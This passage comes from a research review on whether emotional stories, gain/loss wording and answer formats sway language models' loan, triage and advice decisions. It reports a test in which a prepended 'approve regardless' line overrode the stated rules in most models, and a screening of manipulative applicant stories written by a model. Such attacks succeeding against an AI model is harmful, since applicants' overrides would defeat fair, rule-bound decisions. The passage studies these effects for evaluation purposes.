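Chun and Elkins wrote the added text at three levels of emotional intensity and in two styles, fluent and terse. In the most intense fluent text, the writer begs for compassion, describes days spent unable to get out of bed and asks for an exception. In the terse equivalent, the writer makes the same plea in fragments such as "Very bad time. Anxiety bad." Style matters because a system swayed by eloquence would favour people who write well. Nine scenarios, three levels, two styles and three versions make 162 prompts.

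### Results from eight models

The main comparison uses the 108 prompts that contain either a story or a neutral passage and do not change the evidence. In February 2026, Chun and Elkins sent each prompt 20 times to GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B and two Llama models. All eight are far weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. Of the 17,280 calls, 16,564 returned a usable answer.

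Emotional stories shifted the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4; Cohen's h = 0.003), and stronger emotion did not produce a larger shift. The decision differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, a flip rate of 2.9%. Models approved only the version with the emotional story in 88 of those pairs and only the version with the neutral passage in 106. Chance alone easily produces a split like that, so the flips look like noise.

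No single scenario showed a clear effect either. The largest shift was −3.1 points, in the triage case with the oxygen level of 96%, and it went against the patient with the emotional story. The four models that the researchers call frontier models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3) agreed with one another on at least 99.3% of decisions. Llama-3-8B, one of the smallest models, agreed with the other open models on only 71% to 73%.

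Missing answers weaken the evidence for two models. Llama-3.3-70B returned no usable answer in 18.5% of calls. Mistral-7B failed at different rates with emotional and neutral text, which could create or hide a shift. Chun and Elkins therefore treat the Mistral-7B result as only suggestive.

The first version of the paper was based on a smaller experiment from January 2026, with six models at temperature 0 and 12,113 valid answers. That experiment also showed almost no shift, although the flip rate was higher, at 6.3%. After comments from reviewers, Chun and Elkins added two models, raised the temperature, ran many of the checks described below and toned down their claims. In the first version, they proposed models as "neutral arbiters" and put human susceptibility at 110 to 300 times that of models. In the latest version, they call models decision aids and give a factor of roughly 100.

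The first version also has a test with more than two possible answers. Models sorted a patient into one of five levels of urgency and a loan into one of five risk tiers. They chose the right level in 97.2% of triage answers and the right tier in every loan answer. The shift was −1.1 points for triage and zero for the loan. This is the closest the study comes to a severity rating, but it covers only two cases.

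### Showing that an effect is absent

Chun and Elkins used an equivalence test to show that a shift was absent and not merely undetected. They decided in advance that a shift of up to 3 percentage points in either direction would be too small to matter, then checked whether the whole interval for the shift lay within that range, as an interval from −1.7 to +1.4 does. The 3-point limit is a judgement, though. A lender with 100,000 applicants might well care about a shift of that size, since it would change the outcome for 3,000 of them.

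They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers were 18.7 times as probable under the hypothesis that stories have no effect as under the hypothesis that stories have effects of roughly the size reported in people. Someone who started with even odds on the two hypotheses would end up about 95% sure that there was no effect. A different method gave a factor of about 120.

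A Bayes factor depends on the rival hypothesis. The factor fell to 6.2 when Chun and Elkins assumed that any effect would probably be small, and rose to 62.5 when they allowed for very large effects. The data are therefore strong evidence against effects as large as those seen in people, but weaker evidence against slight ones.

The narrow interval also describes only these nine scenarios, which the models answered again and again, and a tenth might behave differently.

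### Removing the instruction to ignore the story

The main prompts label the story as inadmissible and tell the model to ignore it, so one could object that the experiment measures obedience. Chun and Elkins largely accept this description and call their finding "robust instruction compliance under affective pressure", but they also tested whether the result depends on the instruction.

For the first version, the researchers took three open models, removed the instruction and relabelled the story "applicant statement", but the list of rules still excluded hardship stories. For the latest version, they also removed that rule and tried placing the story among the case facts, in the same data record as the credit score. With the story there, the shift was +2.3 points and the interval included zero.

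The answer format might also have helped. In the main experiment, the model had to list the inadmissible facts it had ignored, which could have reminded it to ignore them. Chun and Elkins also tried a shorter format without that list, and they separately let models answer in ordinary prose.

| Change to the test | Shift in approvals (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to ignore the story (three open models, first version) | −2.7 | −5.8 to +0.4 |
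| Shorter answer form | −0.1 | −3.5 to +3.3 |
| Answers in ordinary prose | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
| Reasoning models (o3-mini and DeepSeek R1) | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 |

All four intervals include zero, and none of the estimates shows more approvals for emotional applicants. But every interval extends beyond 3 points, so these checks don't meet the equivalence standard that the main experiment met. Chun and Elkins write that eight of their ten experiments fall entirely inside the band, which doesn't match the intervals they give for the shorter form and for prose. The checks make a large hidden effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a shift of several points.

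The reasoning models are a partial exception to that caution. Their decisions did not shift within any scenario. The overall figure of −1.4 arose because some scenarios had more missing answers than others. Only 581 of 720 calls gave usable answers, so the researchers advise against generalising from these results.

For the first version, Chun and Elkins also searched the models' written reasoning for 847 words typical of the emotional stories and found none. This suggests that the story played no part in the decision, but it is weak evidence by itself because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. A model told to cite only admissible facts would probably also leave the story out of its explanation even if the story had affected its answer.

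Models that resist emotional stories can still yield to other kinds of pressure. When Chun and Elkins added a line at the start of the prompt telling the model to approve regardless, the approval rate rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. The line had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it raised the approval rates of the other seven models by between 47 and 70 percentage points. Adding an emotional story to prompts with this line still made no difference. The models seem to follow orders but treat stories as irrelevant under the rules.

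The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 27 more manipulative stories. Some maximised emotion, some hinted at relevant evidence and some invoked authority or social pressure. These stories produced a shift of +0.6 points, with an interval that included zero. This was a first screening with only five runs per condition, and a determined applicant could revise a story after each refusal.

### Immigration rules and borderline cases

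Reviewers worried that nine scenarios were too few, so Chun and Elkins added five from immigration law. In one, a sponsor must earn at least 125% of the official poverty guideline, and in another, an asylum seeker must file within 365 days. Emotional stories raised approvals by 0.8 points (interval +0.4 to +1.1), which is statistically detectable but well inside the 3-point band.

Almost all of the shift in approvals came from Llama-3-8B, which moved by 6.1 points, or about 0.8 when averaged over the eight models. Six of the eight showed no shift. Llama-3-8B was also poor at applying the rules, passing only 45.4% of the checks in which a relevant fact changed. Mistral-7B passed even fewer, at 40.5%, yet its approvals hardly moved, so poor rule-following doesn't always bring sensitivity to emotion. The asylum scenario had the most extreme stories in the study and produced no shift in any model.

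All of these cases are easy in one respect, because comparing a number with a clear threshold, such as 672 with 680, settles the decision. Chun and Elkins wrote three borderline scenarios to test less certain decisions, but one was not actually borderline. Its applicant had a credit score of exactly 680 and a debt ratio of 39.8%, which meets the rules, and the models approved the applicant every time.

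The medical scenario was harder. The patient's oxygen level was exactly 92%, the pulse was 118 and the confusion came and went. Models gave priority in 74.3% of answers, and the emotional story lowered this by 0.6 points. The interval for that change ran from −11.1 to +10.6 points, so a substantial effect could have gone unnoticed.

In the remaining scenario, a student had finished 40% of an assignment and the rule required "substantial progress". The story raised approvals by 8.2 points, the largest overall shift in the study, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. Llama-3-8B approved 50 points more often with the story, and Grok 4.1 Fast 36.8 points more often. Chun and Elkins warn that so many comparisons will produce a few large gaps by chance, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for further work. But this scenario's rule required the most judgement from the models, and a single such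 case can neither establish an effect nor support the claim that models resist emotion when a rule needs interpreting.

Results from other tasks fit the idea that models stay steady when a question has a determinate answer. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that emotional openings changed scores on most standard benchmarks very little, and that scores varied most on socially grounded tasks. Models can be much less steady when they have no rule to apply. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) found that emotional context made five of six models more likely to endorse a user's premature decision. Models can be unsteady even in legal settings. *Framing Matters* (2026) reports that reframing the same facts, for example by narrating them more vividly, destabilised models' legal decisions.

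The positive controls also limit the claim, because models failed about half of them in two of the three grade appeals. The main support is therefore the loan and triage cases, which use textbook thresholds that may appear in training data. To test for memorisation, Chun and Elkins gave three models unusual cut-offs, such as a credit score of 723, and found the same steadiness. They did not test a story placed before the facts, prompts in other languages or appeals that build up over a long conversation.

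### Are people really less steady?

Chun and Elkins tested no people. They compared their h of 0.003 with a human range of 0.3 to 0.8 taken from published research. Much of that research concerns gain and loss wording, including the disease problem, and none of it tested how people respond to a hardship story presented with a fixed threshold.

They consider a meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues (2006) the closest match. It covers 48 studies of jurors told by a judge to disregard inadmissible evidence. The jurors' verdicts still shifted, with an effect size (h) of about 0.30 to 0.45. But inadmissible evidence can be highly informative. A confession that police obtained illegally may well be true, so a juror has a reason to be moved by it. The hardship stories were designed to contain no such information. A loan officer who saw a credit score of 672 on the form and a minimum of 680 in the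 manual might also refuse nearly every time.

The factor of 100 is also unreliable because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The interval for the models' shift extends to −1.7 points. At their approval rate of about 35%, that would be an effect size (h) of roughly 0.036, and the lowest human figure is only about eight times as large. A safer conclusion is that the models showed no meaningful shift in these cases.

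Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, make a more direct comparison by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the appeal was based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Researchers varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, though only precedent should matter legally.

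Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students, who also took part in the experiment, resembled GPT-4o, so the model was steadier than experienced judges but not than students. The sample of judges was also small, with about eight for each of the four versions of the case.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment that supports this view. Human judges and AI models decided a dispute over which jurisdiction's law should apply. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

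### Whether strict rule-following is desirable

This consistency is valuable when a rule exists to treat like cases alike. An applicant who is too proud or too busy to write a moving letter gets the same decision as one who does. Reviewers can also check the decision by comparing the credit score with the threshold.

But Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, since people can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. Posner and Saran also argue that a model that decides as students do is probably a worse judge than the professionals, unless students judge better than professionals. This assumes that experience made the judges wiser, when it may only have made them more willing to follow their sympathies. Without an independent standard for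 the right decision in the war crimes case, the experiment can't show which is true. Prompts designed to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge failed, so a court that wanted more flexibility could not easily get it from that model.

Following a rule rigidly can be a mistake when common knowledge shows that the rule does not fit. Suppose someone writes, "If Maria is in Italy, she is not in Rome," and then adds that Maria is in Rome. By formal logic, Maria is not in Italy, but a sensible reader rejects the first statement. In *RULEBREAKERS*, Chan and Gaizauskas (2025) tested seven models on cases where logic and common knowledge conflict, and found that most tended to apply the logical rule more rigidly than people would be expected to. A lender's model could make a similar mistake if a credit score of 672 were an obvious clerical error that the rules did not mention.

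Chun and Elkins limit their claim to structured decisions with explicit rules and right answers. They warn that indifference to emotional content could do harm in disability accommodations, asylum decisions and end-of-life care, where compassion is part of a good decision. Even for loans and triage, they want people to keep reviewing the decisions, especially irreversible ones.

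## The view that many shifts come from the test or are fair readings of the wording

There are two separate arguments that a model is not always biased when it gives different advice under two wordings. The first is that the wordings carry different information, so a careful reader should respond to them differently. The second is that the shift comes from how researchers put the question or score the answer.

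### What listeners can infer from a choice of frame

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a framing effect shows irrationality only when the frames are information equivalent, not just logically equivalent. "85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent because each must be true if the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

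An experiment with a measuring cup shows how frames can fail that standard. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe a 4-ounce cup with water up to the 2-ounce line. People are more likely to call it "half empty" if it was full before than if it was empty before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can guess that it was full. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of inference about minced beef, where "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean than that.

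Speakers also reveal their opinions through their choice of wording. In one earlier experiment, people playing a supervisor gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie then described either a strong or a weak team to participants and asked them to report its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention the successes if the team was strong, so a manager who hears about successes has some reason to think well of the team.

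The same reasoning applies to the patient who asks about a treatment with a 60% chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the treatments doctors discuss are better than the usual alternative and half are worse. Doctors mention the chance of failure for 30% of the better treatments and 60% of the worse ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a treatment is worse than the alternative, given that the doctor mentioned failure, is:

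P(worse | failure wording) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

If the doctor mentioned success instead, the chance is 0.2 / 0.55, or about 0.36. Both patients report the same odds, but the one who writes "40% chance of failure" is more likely to have a better alternative, so slightly more cautious advice to that patient would be reasonable.

This inference works only if the person who chose the wording knew how the treatment compares with others. It fails if hospital software prints failure rates for every treatment, or if an experiment assigns the frames at random, although someone who reads only one version can't know the assignment was random. If the message also gives the alternative's success rate, the doctor's wording adds little information.

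Researchers could test whether a shift is a fair inference from the wording by telling the model that software picked the wording at random, or by stating how the alternative performs. A shift that persisted after both changes would be hard to defend as a fair inference. Showing both probabilities in every prompt would be less informative, because it would also remove a shift caused by the words' pleasant or unpleasant associations.

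Many people seem to accept the inference. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants about a doctor who could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or leaving 20% sick, and showed them a pie chart of the results. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of description. Kühberger also thinks that framing effects often reflect sensible communication, but he finds it harder to defend people whose preference for a project changes when its "70% chance of success" is described as a "30% chance of failure".

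### When neither answer is best

McKenzie and colleagues also object to description invariance for a reason that doesn't depend on hints. The principle assumes that a rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that the person either prefers one of any two options or values them exactly equally. But someone may value a hat somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure. If that person buys the hat for $15 one day and declines it at the same price another day, neither choice is a mistake. Similarly, a patient's values may not settle whether a 60% chance of success justifies the burden of a treatment, and then both "yes" and "uncertain" could be acceptable advice.

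This objection weakens the claim that at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. It is less reassuring when one adviser speaks to thousands of people, because patients in the same position would get different advice for reasons unrelated to their values. Individually acceptable choices can also combine badly. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of money bets, the combination that most people chose was worse than the two options they rejected, and vagueness about values cannot justify choosing it.

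### "At least 200 people"

Mandel's argument concerns the disease problem. The sure option states that 200 people will be saved but doesn't mention the other 400. In ordinary speech, a number often sets a minimum. A bank that asks for two forms of identification will accept three, for example. A reader who takes the numbers in the disease problem this way faces two different choices:

| Wording of the sure option | Reading | Possible survivors | Average survivors under the gamble |
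|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people will be saved | At least 200 are saved | 200 to 600 | 200 |
| 400 people will die | At least 400 die | 0 to 200 | 200 |

For this reader, the sure option is at least as good as the gamble's average in the first row and at most as good in the second. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should take the sure option in the first row and the gamble in the second, as most people do.

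*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes a test of this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. After participants chose, Mandel asked how they understood the number in the sure option, and 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read the number as a minimum. When Mandel completed the description ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the share who answered "at least" fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared. Because participants were asked about the meaning after they chose, some may have picked the reading that justified their choice.

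Later experiments make it unlikely that this reading explains the whole effect. In the blog post *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), the researchers Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated one of Mandel's experiments with about 98 people per condition instead of about 38. They found a strong framing effect even when the options said "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". In Mandel's data, "exactly" had reduced the gap between the frames from 32 to 16 percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

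Complete descriptions don't always remove the framing effect either, although most earlier studies found that they did. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 US adults and reports that the effect remained. He aimed for 480 people in the comparison between complete descriptions because an earlier experiment that also found an effect there had only 97.

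McKenzie and colleagues, who defend many framing effects as rational, doubt Mandel's explanation too. They find it implausible that people read a sure win or loss in a money gamble as a minimum. They also concede that nobody has shown that information leakage is the cause in problems of this type. Both options in the disease problem have the same frame, so the wording would have to convey information that favours only one of them.

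### What a model could learn from ordinary speech

None of these experiments tested a language model, but their results suggest that a model could learn from human text to link failure rates with advice against a treatment, as the inheritance view also holds. It could also learn that "200 people" sometimes means at least 200.

Under the inheritance view, the model has copied an error, whereas under the leakage account it has learned a useful inference. Both predict more caution after "40% failure", so a single pair of prompts can't distinguish them.

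Whether a shift is a fair reading of the wording may also depend on where the model is used. A patient who repeats a doctor's words may be passing on the doctor's doubts. But when a record system fills in a template, the wording doesn't convey such doubts, and a model that reacted as if a doctor had chosen it would be making a mistake. Reacting to wording could therefore be reasonable in a chat but harmful in an automated loan or triage system.

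### Scoring that marks right answers wrong

The argument about test design is that a model's answers may change less than its scores do. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined prompt sensitivity, the change in a model's test performance when someone rephrases the prompt. They tested seven models, including Gemma-2, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on questions from six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used 12 prompt templates that kept the questions the same but varied the instructions and the answer format, such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers.

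They then scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the older method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. For open questions, it uses fixed rules to pick out an answer and match it to the correct one, so it can reject a right answer in an unexpected form. The newer method has a second language model judge whether each answer means the same as the correct one.

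On the ARC-Challenge benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older, rigid scoring method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent between templates, as their average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Both methods gave steady results on a mathematics benchmark whose fixed rules already recognised equivalent expressions. This supports the conclusion that rigid scoring caused much of the apparent sensitivity.

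However, average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. This share was 48% on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond. Steady average accuracy is therefore of limited reassurance to a patient, who gets only one answer. The study also used questions that have a correct answer, and did not compare gain and loss frames.

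### Yes-or-no questions and rating scales

The answer format can change the judgement itself as well as its score. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models played survey respondents with assigned backgrounds and judged 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and 213 news headlines. They sometimes rated an item on a scale and sometimes chose between two answers. To compare the formats, the researchers counted any rating above the middle of the scale as favourable.

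| Task | Answer format | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a statement | Scale from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
| | "Yes" means support | 60.7% |
| | "1" means support, "0" means oppose | 65.7% |
| | "0" means support, "1" means oppose | 58.7% |
| Positive view of a headline | Scale from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| | Neutral labels, "K" and "L" | 24.6% |
| | "Yes" means positive | 23.2% |
| | "No" means positive | 59.3% |

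The models gave less favourable answers when they had only two options, even with neutral labels, so avoidance of the word "yes" can't be the whole cause. The last row shows a separate tendency to answer "no". When asked whether a headline was negative, the models answered "no" so often that most headlines counted as positive. This resembles the lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in moral advice. People may not share this tendency. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents said "yes" more often with two options than with a scale.

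Yes/no answers and ratings out of 10 may not measure quite the same thing, since a model could reserve "yes" for clear support and still give a lukewarm statement 6 out of 10. Suppose a model's support for a treatment is 6.4 out of 10 under the gain frame and 5.6 under the loss frame. If a tester counts every rating above 5 as support, the advice has not changed. But if the model answers "yes" only when its support exceeds 6, its answer changes from "yes" to "no". Two studies of the same model could therefore report framing effects of different sizes because they used different answer formats.

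### The dispute over a health chatbot

In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot for the public, recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the test resembled an exam. The prompts required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D, rely only on the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

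Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. They gave the models 17 scenarios they had written, both in the exam format and as ordinary messages from patients. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with ordinary messages. All five models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as an emergency in every trial. In one version of an asthma emergency, correct answers rose from 12 to 20 out of 25.

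To find the cause, the researchers kept the medical content of the asthma case the same and changed only how the models could answer. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. Both Claude models were right in all 25 trials with either format.

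This is strong evidence that a letter format can make a model give a dangerous answer when it would otherwise give a safe one, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran the original study's prompts for asthma and ketoacidosis, in 16 versions each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all of them, despite the forced letters. Claude Opus 4.6, which the letters had not affected before, did so in only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the ketoacidosis versions. Removing the exam instructions step by step improved some models' results and worsened others'.

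The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how health chatbots in general perform. But the replication did not test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health performs better than the figure suggests. Even with ordinary messages, the five models it did test chose the wrong level of urgency about three times in ten. Two of those models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also classified the free-text answers. They agreed in 94.7% of cases, but no clinician checked their classifications.

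### Rewording an option in a kidney allocation

Some of the choices models make hardly change when the options are relabelled. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney when the only difference was that one had harmed their own health, for instance by smoking. The options were Patient A, Patient B or "decide randomly". Models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials, whereas 67.6% of people in an earlier study gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit.

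This strong preference might have come from the third option's label, so Hosseini and colleagues repeated the question with different labels for the same kind of procedure. They tested five of the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The models chose the option in 79.3% of trials when it was labelled "decide randomly", 77.8% when it was labelled "leave it to chance" and 73.5% when it was labelled "flip a coin", a spread of less than 6 percentage points.

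The rate fell to 59.1% when the option said "decline to choose". That drop is a fair response to a different option, because declining doesn't give the two patients an equal chance of the kidney. Models also varied around these averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the third option every time, while Llama 3.3 70B was the most sensitive to its wording.

Changing the procedure affected the answers more than changing the label did. In the main experiment, the models answered a series of scenarios in one long conversation, as the human participants had done. When the researchers put each question in a fresh conversation, the share of answers that favored deciding randomly fell from 83% to 64%. It was still the most common answer, but the long conversation had made the preference look stronger.

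### What each argument can explain

Information leakage can explain modest shifts in ratings of a single option, such as ChatGPT's move from 5 to 4 when the description of a medicine changed from positive to negative. It is a much less convincing explanation for GPT-4's lung cancer answers, because a hint about a doctor's attitude would have had to outweigh the statistics in the same message to cut recommendations for surgery so sharply. It also cannot justify the biased answer to Knipper and colleagues' question about two surgeons, because the other surgeon has the better numbers. The "at least" reading may account for part of a model's shift on the disease problem if the descriptions of the sure options are incomplete. In that case, adding "exactly" and completing the descriptions should remove that part of the shift.

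Test design can explain why results differ between studies, why models lean towards "no", and why a benchmark score jumps when only the template changes. It is a weaker explanation for a shift between two prompts that use the same answer format and scoring. Zhang and colleagues kept both the same, and changing the frame altered the advice more often than repeating an identical prompt did. GPT-4 gave its lung cancer answers in free text, so having to choose a lettered option can't have caused the shift in those answers.

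An effect of the answer format can also be a real fault in a deployed system. Hospital software may accept only one of four urgency codes, and people often ask an assistant for a plain yes or no. If GPT-5.2 selects the code for routine care and the software reads only that code, the patient waits, even though the model would have recommended the emergency department in a written answer. Developers need to test such a system with the answer format it will use.

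## Whether gain or loss wording changes the advice

The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026 provides the most direct evidence on gain and loss wording. Its versions of each scenario differ only in how they state the odds. Across seven models, switching from gain to loss wording changed the recommendation in about a third of cases, usually towards more caution.

### How the benchmark works

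The researchers used GPT-5 to draft 288 decisions, then screened and refined them to a final set of 240, with 60 each in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each involves an action with an uncertain result, such as signing a settlement in a workplace dispute or quitting a part-time job to prepare for an exam.

A template then adds a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome, worded in one of three ways. The gain frame gives the chance that the action will lead to a good outcome, and the loss frame gives the chance that it will not. A third version gives "the estimated probability of a positive outcome". Zhang and colleagues call it neutral, but it still mentions only the good outcome, so they rely mainly on the comparison between gain and loss. The 240 scenarios, four probabilities and three frames make 2,880 prompts. Two people checked that both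 wordings of each scenario posed the same decision, and that the loss version didn't make the consequences sound more severe.

Each model received each prompt in a separate call. It gave a recommendation, a short explanation, and ratings from 1 to 5 for risk, its confidence, and how strongly its answer supported a concrete course of action. This produced 6,644 complete groups, each with one model's valid answers to all three wordings of a scenario at one probability.

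### One investment in two wordings

In one of the finance scenarios, a user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The prompt is worded either as a gain, with a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, or as a loss, with a 40% chance that it will not. Both versions end with "What should I do?"

Suppose a model answers "uncertain, risk 3" to the first prompt and "no, risk 4" to the second. The answer changes category but does not directly reverse. The difference could matter a lot to the user, because the model leaves the decision open in the first case and advises them to keep their money in the second.

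Neither answer is clearly wrong, because the prompts leave out how much the startup might pay. If success turned the $8,000 into $16,000 and failure lost all of it, the investment would return $9,600 on average (0.6 × $16,000), more than it cost. If success returned only $12,000, the average would be $7,200, less than it cost. A model therefore has a good reason to hesitate, but both prompts omit the figure, so the omission can't explain why the model would hesitate at one wording and refuse at the other.

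### Most changes involve "uncertain"

The recommendation changed category in 2,153 of the 6,644 groups, or 32.4%. It reversed between yes and no in only 42.

| Change from gain to loss wording | Groups | Share of all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain to no | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| Yes to uncertain | 681 | 10.2% |
| No to uncertain, or uncertain to yes | 129 | 1.9% |
| Reversal between yes and no | 42 | 0.6% |
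| No change | 4,491 | 67.6% |

The first two rows show moves towards caution, and they make up 92% of all the changes. Random variation would have produced about as many moves away from caution.

If a study counted only reversals, wording would appear to matter in about one case in 160. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get a perfect score because it never reversed its advice, even though its advice changed category in 22.8% of groups.

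The difference between "uncertain" and "no" can matter because people often ask for advice when they are already inclined to act. A cautious person would hold back after either answer, but someone who wants to back a friend's startup could take "uncertain" as permission and "no" as a warning.

### Larger shifts when the odds are poor

Loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.285 points on average. The increase was about five times as large at a 20% chance of success as at an 80% chance. The effect of loss wording on the models' stated confidence also depended on the chance of success.

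| Chance of a good outcome | Change in risk rating under loss wording | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.535 | +0.794 |
| 40% | +0.287 | +0.555 |
| 60% | +0.209 | +0.194 |
| 80% | +0.109 | −0.138 |

When success was unlikely, loss wording made the models' answers more pessimistic and more confident. This would fit the most common change in the benchmark, from "uncertain" to "no". When the chance of success was 80%, loss wording made the models slightly less confident, which would fit a move from "yes" to "uncertain".

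A simple explanation is that models give slightly less weight to a failure they have to infer than to one the prompt states. If so, the shift would grow with the chance of failure, which is 80% in the first row and 20% in the last. The figures roughly fit this, since dividing each risk shift by the chance of failure gives values between 0.48 and 0.67. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other causes could produce a similar pattern.

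### Differences between models

All seven models gave higher risk ratings under loss wording, but they differed widely in how often their advice changed.

| Model | Category change | Direct reversal | Risk shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.729 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.448 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.069 |
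| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.115 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the overall figure, but the other six models still average about 27%, so the effect doesn't depend on one weak model. GPT-5 changed its recommendation more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini, so newer models weren't always steadier.

The order of the models is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and gave them to three of the models. Overall, the models changed category in 34.2% of the conversational pairs, close to the 36.8% for the same scenarios in the original wording. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed category in 32.0% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 14.1%, which reverses their order in the full benchmark. A hospital choosing between those two models could therefore reach opposite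 conclusions depending on the style of its test prompts.

### Checks with human raters and repeated prompts

The models gave their risk ratings on request, using a scale whose points the prompt did not define. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked three people with computer-science backgrounds to rate 140 pairs of responses. The raters did not know which model had written a response, which frame it had answered or what ratings the model had given.

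Raters judged that the responses to loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and steered the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). They found no significant difference in how certain the responses sounded. The raters agreed only moderately, and a response that repeats "40%" may have revealed which wording it was answering. Still, the ratings suggest that a reader could notice the shift in the text itself.

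With the conversational prompts, answers to different frames disagreed in 34.3% of comparisons, compared with 7.1% when the same prompt was repeated, so noise can account for only a small part of the effect. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced disagreement to about the noise level. Instructing the model to ignore the frame helped less.

This is strong evidence that the wording of the odds affects advice when a prompt contains little other information. The scenarios are only a sentence or two long, and a user who gave details about costs, savings and alternatives might get more consistent advice.

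### When the model can read more

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* tests how extra information affects choices between a sure option and a gamble. Each of its four scenarios puts 600 units at risk, such as people in an outbreak or hectares in a wildfire. The six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered without a reasoning step. Given only the scenario, they chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording.

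The models could also choose up to four of seven cards with details about the options, such as cost, timing and the worst case. Every model's gap was smaller with two cards than with none. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 11 with two and 4 with four. But GPT-4o-mini's gap grew again, from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four.
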